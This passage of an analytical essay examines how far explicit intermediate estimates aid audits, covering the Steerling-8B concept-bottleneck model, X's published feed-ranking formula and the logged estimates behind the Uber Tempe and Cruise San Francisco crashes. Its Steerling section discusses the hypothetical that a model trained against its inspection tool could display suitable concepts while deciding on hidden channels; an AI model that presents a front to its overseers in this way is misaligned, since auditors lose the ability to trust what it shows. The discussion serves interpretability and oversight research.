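logit = known part · w + discovered part · w + residual · w

contribution of one concept = score × (concept vector · w)

Here w is the token's list of weights. To use invented numbers, if a tenancy law concept has a score of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector with the weights for "must" is 2.5, the concept contributes 2.0 to the logit for "must". If other known concepts add 1, discovered concepts subtract 2 and the residual adds 1, the logit is 2. An auditor can read off the 2.0 exactly, but explaining the score of 0.8 would require understanding the 32 layers before it, which are as opaque as in any other model.

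The sum in step 4 always equals the original hidden state because the residual is whatever the concepts leave out. This would be true even if someone replaced every concept vector with random numbers, so exactness alone doesn't make the split informative. How much an auditor learns from the split depends on how small the residual is and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Guide Labs' earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested that restriction on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so the restriction removed nearly half of the model's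 improvement over guessing. The team kept the residual but randomly switched off some of it during training so that the model would rely on it less.

### How much passes through the concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, puts the concepts' share of the output at over 84%. The technical report gives 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, which leaves 12.4% and 10.7% for the residual. It calculates the share from the sizes of the three parts, ignoring their signs:

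concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

This figure combines the known concepts, which Guide Labs named in advance, with the discovered concepts, which the model found itself, so it doesn't show how much passes through the known ones. Most of it could come from the discovered concepts, since they are trained to capture whatever the known ones miss. Guide Labs names discovered concepts afterwards by looking at the tokens each one promotes most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode. Discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, and known ones 0.35 to 0.45.

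The concept share also describes only one token's logit, whereas the model chooses between tokens. In the invented example, the concept share for "must" is 5/6, or 83%. Suppose the known and discovered parts are the same for "may", but the residual is −1 instead of +1. The logit for "may" is then 0, and its concept share is also 83%. The model prefers "must" by about 7 to 1, entirely because of the residual. This case is extreme, but most concepts in the library are topics, and tenancy law is equally relevant whether a landlord must or may return a deposit. An auditor can avoid this problem by applying the same formula to the difference between the two logits, which also splits exactly into known, discovered and residual parts.

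### Amplifying and suppressing concepts

Guide Labs amplifies a concept by adding its vector to the model's hidden states while the model writes. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each. Another language model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read. Amplification raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

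The technical report adds a comparison with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The comparison uses 72 concepts and scores from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either one is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
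| After main training, amplified | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, amplified | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Amplifying a concept produced more of it than prompting did, but the text was worse. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs amplified them. Guide Labs therefore injected concept vectors during further training and rewarded the model for scoring the injected concept highly and using words typical of it. In a controlled comparison, this raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 with little effect on general ability. The training also makes amplification weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model trained to respond to an injected vector will do so whether or not the same concept drives its output without intervention.

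Suppression has a similar weakness. Subtracting a concept's contribution makes the words it promotes less likely, but makes the words it was suppressing more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their remedy is to push away from the concept inside the network and also directly lower the logits of the words it promotes. The size of that reduction doesn't depend on how active the concept was, so, like a word filter, it would remove publishing words even if the model had chosen them for some other reason.

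The largest reported effect comes from a safety test. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that steering reduced the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%, using requests from WildGuard, a public data set. It also reports that this beat fine-tuning a Llama model of the same size on 10,000 corrective examples. The method suppressed selected concepts and also used "response steering", which overwrites the model's concept scores with the pattern for "I cannot help with that". The result is good evidence that the scores affect the output, but poor evidence that an audit had found the cause of the harmful answers, because a refusal pattern can replace an answer whatever caused it. A model that refused everything would score 0% on this test, so interpreting the 29% also requires the refusal rate on harmless requests.

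### Performance and the scaling claim

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, mostly from the other developers' reports.

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
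| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of its peers, close to the 10% that Guide Labs quotes. After instruction tuning, the gap is 26%. The peers all date from 2023 to early 2025. The models also differ in data and training methods, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

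Guide Labs addresses that with pairs of smaller models, one trained with the layer and one without. It claims that as models grow, the penalty for adding the layer stays small and fixed, and the model becomes easier to interpret. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) lists four measures that improve with computing power: how well the model detects known concepts, how well it separates the known and discovered parts, the concept share, and how well a concept's name matches the words it promotes.

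Guide Labs says it tested the claim across a thousandfold range of compute, but the controlled runs cover much less. Models with the concept layer used from 10^19 to about 3 × 10^20 operations, a 30-fold range, and models without it used from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20. The two groups overlap over only about a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times as many as the largest run with a concept layer in this study, so the claim of a fixed penalty is an extrapolation at that size.

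The extrapolation from small models held up fairly well for the measures that Guide Labs could check. Based on computing power alone, it predicted a concept share of 91.5% for Steerling-8B, and the actual figure was 87.6%. The match between names and words scored 3.77 out of 5, against a prediction of 3.87. The result for separation, where lower is better, is less clear. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, better than the predicted 2.16. But a more detailed fit that treats model size and training data separately, and explains the small models better, predicted 0.62. Instruction tuning then raised the score from 1.55 to 2.86, so the known and discovered parts overlap more in the version people would chat with.

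### Could the labels be a front?

The LessWrong forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that Guide Labs trains the concept layer to match labels and then treats the match as insight into the model. It calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool meant to inspect it. The model could learn to display suitable concepts while basing its decisions on something else.

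Several of Guide Labs' results would look the same if this were true. The release announcement reports that known-concept scores agree well with the labels (0.962 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but scores from a front would agree with them too. In a study of 34 concepts, people shown typical words for a concept rated the library's name for it 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50. This supports the names, but the participants judged them against words from the training text, not against anything the model did.

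The objection fails if taken literally. A concept's contribution is the amount it adds to the logit, so a concept with a large contribution can't be idle. But the model's decision can still depend on something other than the concepts people see. The model can use the residual or the discovered part, or a known concept's score can contain extra information, a problem known as leakage in image classifiers. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The contribution calculated for that concept would be correct, but its name would be misleading.

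To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's own scores with the true labels for part of the training. In a smaller model, phasing this out completely during the main training run lowered the match between concepts' names and the words they promote from about 3.7 to 2.6. Benchmark results stayed the same, so concepts can evidently lose their meaning without hurting performance. Guide Labs phased out the replacement in Steerling-8B's later training, and the match held at 3.77, but that measure covers only the words a concept promotes, not what else its score encodes.

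Removing channels from the finished model is a more direct test. Guide Labs ran one version, and its release announcement reports that dropping the residual had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks, with the figures in a chart. This is evidence that the residual isn't decisive, at least for the kinds of question in those benchmarks. It doesn't show whether performance depends on the named concepts or the discovered ones. Removing the discovered part as well would answer that, but the announcement reports no such run. A test for leakage would replace the known scores with true labels and measure how much performance drops. The result would be harder to interpret, because the labels apply to whole passages and a drop could simply reflect their coarseness.

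All the measurements of Steerling-8B here come from its developer, Guide Labs. Outsiders can run the model, and in *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige ran it on a local machine. Guide Labs' public code doesn't train the model, but outsiders can use it to repeat the residual test and try the test without discovered concepts.

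## Predicted likes and replies in X's feed

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, ranks the posts in its For You feed with a sum much like the one in Steerling-8B's last layer. A model predicts how likely one particular viewer is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reply) × P(reply) + … + weight(report) × P(report)

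Each probability is an explicit estimate. It is easier to check than a concept score such as "red wing", because X soon learns whether the viewer replied, without needing annotators. Outsiders can read the formula and the weights, but they can't see the predictions.

### Scoring two posts

Suppose the feed has to rank a photo of a dog and an argument about rent control for one viewer. The weights in this table are those X published in August 2026, as listed in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The probabilities are invented.

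| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: adds | Argument: probability | Argument: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
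| Score | | | 0.066 | | 0.100 |

The argument ranks first because of its predicted replies, although this viewer is less than half as likely to like it as the photo. If a second viewer has the same probabilities except for a 0.05% chance of reporting the argument, the argument's score drops to 0.030 and the photo ranks first.

X then adjusts the scores. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, which would put the argument at 0.075, still ahead of the photo. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, an author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. The walk-through also describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. With that bonus, the argument would score 0.55.

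Some steps that determine what a viewer sees don't use the score. X removes duplicates and posts the viewer has already seen before it ranks anything, and a separate filter can let the author's followers see a post labeled as spam but hide it from everyone else. So even with every predicted probability, an auditor couldn't tell from those alone whether a post reached a given person.

### Why the weights don't count past actions

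When X published the weights, many readers took them as a fixed number of points for each action. Social Media Today, a trade publication, described replies as worth around 5 points each. Others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The formula uses the predicted chances that a given viewer will like or report a post. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct the misreading that it counts the likes and reports a post already has. As Antipov explains, the report weight is large because reports are rare. The predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. For a post with that ratio, the predicted reports take away less than half of what the predicted likes add, even though the report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight.

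Past actions affect the ranking indirectly, because the model learns from them. X's comments in the code suggest that reporting a post mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like those who reported it, and the ranking ignores reports from people who reached the post by a direct link. This makes it harder for a group to bury a post by reporting it together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could still influence moderation systems outside the formula.

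The weights are also a poor guide to what X values. According to a code comment cited in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), another walk-through, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people do it. A large weight can even have less effect on the ranking than a small one. Suppose the predicted chance of a like typically varies by 5 percentage points between posts, and the chance of copying the link by 0.1 points. Likes then move scores by 0.025 and copied links by 0.020, although the weight for copied links is 40 times larger. For the coverage check, which measures how much of the ranking depends on each action, an auditor would need to know how the predictions vary, and X hasn't published that.

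### Four releases

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that Twitter published the weights in its ranking formula separately because it changed them too often to keep them with the code. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Narayanan called the formula the most important part of the release and said this was the first time a major platform had published one.

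An update in September 2025 added 65,319 lines of code and the use of Grok, X's language model, to label posts. Readers could learn less about the formula from this update because all 30 weights were set to 0.0, a default that X can replace with real values when the system runs.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X opened a new repository with a rewritten system on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to update it every four weeks. A single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now made the predictions. X had adapted it from Grok. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the researcher Thickstun argues that more of the decisions had moved into neural networks that even X's engineers may not understand. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly objects that any political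 bias would now be inside the trained model, whereas readers could find some preferences in the earlier code. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the repository's description, records a 15 May update that let outsiders run an example of the system from end to end. According to *X published the real rules of reach*, the May version showed how the system was built but not the settings it ran on.

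X published the weights in August 2026, along with its filters and the code for training the ranking model. The reply weight was now 5.0, while likes and reposts still had their 2023 weights of 0.5 and 1.0. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes X's head of product, Keith Coleman, saying that people could run the ranker outside the company.

The weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release, gives weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested" in a version from after 24 November. These figures rest on one person's reading of the repository. The "not interested" penalty has become slightly milder compared with likes, falling from 86 times the like weight in August to 79 times in the later version. Mick presents the penalty as harsher because its weight was −43.2 in August, but a ranking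 depends only on how the weights compare with each other.

### Changing the formula and keeping the predictions

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, used the published formula to investigate whether X's ranking helps posts that link to unreliable websites. They suspected that the problem was adding the predictions together. In the 2023 formula, a given rise in the chance of a reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as the same rise in the chance of a like, and this exchange rate was the same for every post. Enough predicted likes could therefore make up for a complete lack of predicted replies. Li and Gao prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts exactly as some weighted sum would, so choosing better weights cannot remove this property.

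They proposed a gate that would remove it:

gated score = weighted sum × σ((reply and quote part − θ) / s)

The reply and quote part is the amount those two predictions add to the weighted sum, and σ is the squashing function used in probes. If this part is far below the threshold θ, the post loses most of its score, no matter how many likes the model predicts. The constant s sets how abruptly the score falls.

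Since Li and Gao had no access to X's trained model, they built a small substitute with the same architecture as the 2023 ranker. It predicted replies, retweets, likes and quotes from 18 features of the author, the post and the time of day, whereas the original used several thousand. Their data came from 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, written while X was using the 2023 system. They classed posts as low- or high-credibility based on the websites the posts linked to, a method that labeled only 2.2% of them. A simulator then gave each post views in proportion to its score, and simulated users responded at the predicted rates.

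They compared five scoring rules on 2,500 posts of each class. The predictions stayed the same, so any difference came from the rule. The gate reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones by about 38 views per post, in a simulation where the median post got about 101. Halving the reply weight instead gave low-credibility posts a relative gain of 1.5 views.

Li and Gao say the gate narrows the credibility gap, which is confusing because low-credibility posts already got fewer views than high-credibility posts. Among the labelled posts, they averaged about a third as many views on X and a little over a third in the simulation, and the gate put them further behind. The result therefore shows only that X's formula gives unreliable sources more reach than a gated formula would, not that it gives them more reach than mainstream news.

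The researchers also tried 2,083 other sets of weights. About three quarters of them helped low-credibility posts, and 1% achieved at least half of the gate's effect. Completely ignoring likes and retweets achieved only 7% of that effect. X's August 2026 weights, which cut the weight on replies to 5.0, made no significant difference compared with the 2023 weights.

Their conclusion that new weights are not a usable alternative seems too strong, though. Among weights that kept the order of posts very close to X's (a correlation of at least 0.95), the best achieved 24% of the gate's effect. Loosening that requirement to 0.90 raised the figure to 64%. A platform willing to reorder its feed a little more could get much of the benefit without a gate.

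There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect on X itself:

- The gate left the top tenth of posts unchanged and mostly rearranged the middle. On X, the most-viewed tenth of the labelled posts received 98% of all views, compared with 83% in the simulation, so the middle matters less on the real platform.
- Even in the simulation, a fairly strict threshold cut low-credibility posts' share of views by only about 8%. A share of 40% would become 37%.
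- The substitute model makes one prediction per post, whereas X makes one for each viewer and post. Its predicted chance of a reply averaged 24% for low-credibility posts and 28% for high-credibility ones in a matched sample. In the whole collection, there were about two replies per thousand views. The predictions may still order posts sensibly, but they aren't realistic probabilities for a single viewer.

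The gate also penalizes many credible posts. It cut scores by more than half for 63% of low-credibility posts and 47% of high-credibility posts.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that explicit estimates help oversight. Two outsiders found a questionable property in a commercial ranking system, proposed a specific change and estimated its downsides, all without X's cooperation. They could do so because the formula combines named predictions in a way anyone can copy. If X's network had turned each post directly into a score, they would have had no separate rule to change.

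### What the code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read X's code to find out how much of the ranking an outsider can inspect. Their November 2026 audit covers the repository as X updated it in September 2025, not the separate one X opened in January 2026, so their findings do not describe the current ranker.

The 2025 repository has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer began with the code that assembles the finished feed and followed each decision back to whatever produced it. They set aside code that nothing in the running system calls, and sorted the remaining components into four classes:

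- Class I: the code contains both the logic and the values. An example is the rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- Class II: the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere. The 30 ranking weights belong here.
- Class III: the code calls a model or service that X hasn't released. This includes the model that predicts likes and replies.
- Class IV: the code contains only a name. One example is a table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds for reasons the release doesn't give.

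Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on something missing from the release. The missing items include both ranking models, the production values of the weights, Grok's instructions for labeling posts, and the switches that turn whole components on or off. The code showed that the default model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, but not which of them X rewarded. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer used. Without checking which code ran, they would have reported these as dead ends too.

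The effect of a paid blue checkmark on ranking is harder to determine from X's 2025 code than from its 2023 code. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer run in the 2025 code. Instead, the ranking model receives the author's subscription status as one of its inputs. That status may raise the predictions a lot, slightly or not at all, and an outsider would need the model to find out.

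When the Grok layer is on, it can label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also log how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, and the researchers couldn't tell whether an unreleased service uses those logs. Reading the released code can show that a label affects the ranking, but it can't rule out an effect through code that X has kept private.

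The August 2026 release filled some of the same gaps for the new system, most obviously the weights. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists what X still withholds, including the ranking model's trained parameters, the instructions for its labelling system and several severity cutoffs for violations. People can run the ranker outside X, as Coleman said, but without the trained parameters their copy won't make the same predictions as the live one.

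Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, the ranking ignores predicted replies for these posts. The final switch for this is not in the public code, but Mick thinks it is probably on. If so, the model can still predict a 3% chance of a reply to the rent control argument while the prediction adds nothing to the score, and a reader relying on the published formula would get the ranking wrong.

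Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X has also begun testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts. The summary does not include the predicted likes and replies that determine a post's score.

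Narayanan anticipated much of this in 2023. A ranking model learns from users' behaviour, so releasing it could expose private data, but without it nobody can work out why a particular post reached a particular person. Narayanan considers the data more important than the code, because two algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Even the full model would not show how much the multipliers for subscribers change their reach, because users react to what they see and the system learns from their reactions. Narayanan therefore warned against assuming that the multipliers give subscribers two or four times the reach. The real effect could be smaller or larger, and only Twitter could measure it, by experimenting on its users.

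### Do people want what they engage with?

Even if the missing pieces were public and every prediction were accurate, the score would measure what people are likely to do, which may not be what they want to see. Someone may reply to the rent control argument because it is interesting or infuriating, and P(reply) is the same in both cases.

In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the newest posts from accounts they followed. In early 2023, they recruited 806 users, collected both sets of posts for each, and asked each person about them in random order. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not the political posts in it. Li and Gao summarise the study as showing that the algorithm amplifies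 divisive content that users say they don't want.

This is fairly strong evidence because each person rated both sets of real posts from their own feed. But survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what people want, since some may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy an argument. Milli and colleagues also found that a feed based on stated preferences would contain less anger and hostility but might reinforce echo chambers.

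The study predates the current ranker. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study, which concludes that X's feed still treats outrage as a sign of interest. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the feed's misalignment to tensions within engagement. If this is right, more accurate predictions of engagement won't fix the misalignment.

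The published formula at least shows which behaviour X has chosen to reward. In 2023, Narayanan was glad that the formula apparently contained no prediction of how long someone would look at a post, because people often stare at things they would never choose to see. The August 2026 formula includes one, weighted at 0.004 per second. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a predicted 12.5 seconds of viewing adds 0.05, the same amount the dog photo gained from its 10% chance of a like. Narayanan also approved of the heavy penalty for "not interested", since it lets people teach the system what they don't want. That is the closest thing in the formula to a stated preference, but it only helps with people who use the button.

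Li and Gao's gate has the same problem. It treats predicted replies and quotes as signs of thought, because writing takes more effort than liking a post. In their data, posts with more anger or disgust had only a slightly higher ratio of retweets to replies than calmer posts, and this difference was less than a quarter of the difference for links to unreliable sites. The gate may therefore hold back some unreliable sources, but it would probably do little to reduce the anger that Milli and colleagues found.

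## Object labels and predicted paths in self-driving cars

After a serious crash, investigators can often get from a self-driving car what outsiders can't get from X: the estimates that the system made in one particular case. These are easiest to read in a modular driving system, which works in stages and can log what each stage passes to the next:

sensor data → labelled objects → predicted paths → driving plan

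Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the data. Perception software detects objects, gives each a label such as "pedestrian", and tracks its position and speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses a route and speed that avoid those paths. The labels and paths are explicit estimates, and a mistake in one can affect every later stage.

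### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from Uber's logs. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

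| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
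| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software didn't predict that she would enter it until 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why. To predict a path, the software combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its label. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly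 in the car's way.

Uber's software might have mispredicted the pedestrian's path even if it had kept her earlier positions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her label had held long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. The software did not assign pedestrians away from crosswalks the goal of crossing the road, but it could project a path from a pedestrian's speed if it kept recognising the person as one.

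Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limit allowed, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the collision was still unavoidable, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

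The late prediction probably mattered more than that one-second delay. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, the car needed about 40 metres to stop from 43 mph within Uber's braking limits. It was only about 22 metres from the point of impact when 1.2 seconds remained. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres away and needed about 42 to stop. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash without emergency braking.

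### Which conclusions depended on the log

The car's log records that it first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and shows no sensor failure, so the fault was in labelling and prediction. In the videos from the car's forward-facing cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, and someone with only the video might conclude that the car could not have detected her much earlier.

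The logged plan shows that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction when its speed fell from 44.8 to 40.5 mph over the last four seconds. The drop is also misleading, because it looks like a reaction to her.

Uber also used its knowledge of the faulty steps to decide what to repair. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. Uber then ran the crash's sensor data through a later version of the software. In that simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the sensor data were sufficient, though Uber ran the simulation itself. The new version also included other changes, so we can't tell from the test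 how much each repair contributed.

An audit of the driving software's estimates alone would have missed the probable cause of the crash, which the NTSB gave as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before, nearly the whole time the software was mislabelling the pedestrian. The audit would also have missed Uber's weak safety culture, which the NTSB blamed on the basis of company records and interviews. Nor would it have shown that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

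### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, stopped, and then pulled forward about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published the results, with confidential details blacked out, in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

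Exponent went through the taxi's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. The labels were right until the Nissan hit the woman. The software had identified her as a pedestrian and tracked her for 35 seconds. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planner compared each path only with the taxi's own route, so it did not check whether the two might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software intermittently lost track of her. It began braking 0.25 seconds before the taxi hit her because something was occupying the space ahead, not because it recognised a person there.

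People disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But it also calculated that braking could have prevented contact as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a computer could have braked in time. He also criticises the taxi for speeding up earlier, while she was crossing its lane. Its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but speeding up was still a bad decision because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

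The causes of the second movement are clearer. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated where the impact had occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact, and used this estimate to choose a response. Just before this collision, the lidar sensors used for the estimate detected only the woman's raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong. The software classified the crash as a side collision, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane rather than an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so after about a twentieth of a second at a standstill, it drove on to find a better place to stop.

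Exponent ruled out the software's trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian as a cause of the second movement, although the problem resembles the fault in Tempe. Cruise's collision response treated every object that wasn't a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable person, so a correct label would have led to the same manoeuvre. The relevant error was in the estimate of her position. Auditors need to know how the system uses an estimate, because an obvious error in the log may have had no effect on the decision they are investigating.

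The taxi stopped dragging the woman because of another estimate, that the vehicle was malfunctioning. The software inferred this when her body resisted the taxi's movement and one rear wheel turned differently from the others. It stopped the taxi without detecting that someone was underneath. Koopman notes that without that estimate, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled its driving software for a fault that matched the diagnosis. The collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay still, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. As in Tempe, explicit estimates had helped engineers find a fault small enough to repair.

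### Readable estimates that nobody acted on

Both systems had produced useful warning signs before or during the crashes. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, a situation Uber trained them for. If Uber's engineers had searched earlier logs for moving objects whose labels kept changing, they might have found the weakness before anyone died.

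The operator could not make up for the software's errors by reading its estimates. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and the system gave no alert when it began to delay braking. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put a second employee in each car to monitor its path on a laptop and note unexpected behaviour. It then gave both jobs to the driver, partly to run more cars. A second employee could have watched the road or noticed that the driver wasn't watching it, but might not have spotted the changing labels in time.

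In San Francisco, the taxi had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her and detected a collision. Koopman argues that this combination should have stopped the taxi from moving again without human approval. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. Its cameras showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them.

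Cruise was also slow to pass on what its data showed. An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath, and later that morning more than 100 employees knew. In meetings that day with federal and state regulators, Cruise tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise published with Exponent's, concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that employees intentionally misled regulators, but it called Cruise's approach fundamentally flawed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of leaving out the taxi's second movement.

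Investigators can therefore use a good log to find which part failed, but the log prevents a crash only if someone checks it beforehand or the software responds to signs of error. A car could slow down when an object's label keeps changing, for example, or remain stopped when a pedestrian disappears from tracking just before a collision. Such rules would cause some unnecessary stops, which Uber was trying to avoid when it delayed braking.

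### Networks trained end to end

In end-to-end training, developers train all the parts of a driving network together to improve its driving, so they don't have to decide what each part should pass to the next. The network can learn to use details that a list of labelled objects leaves out, such as the way a pedestrian is turning, but it may hold those details only as implicit estimates.

End-to-end training doesn't rule out explicit intermediate estimates. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, not whether it has separate modules. A network can also produce object labels and a driving path side by side, as Waymo's research model EMMA does from camera images. An auditor can read EMMA's object list, but the list alone does not show that the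 path depends on it.

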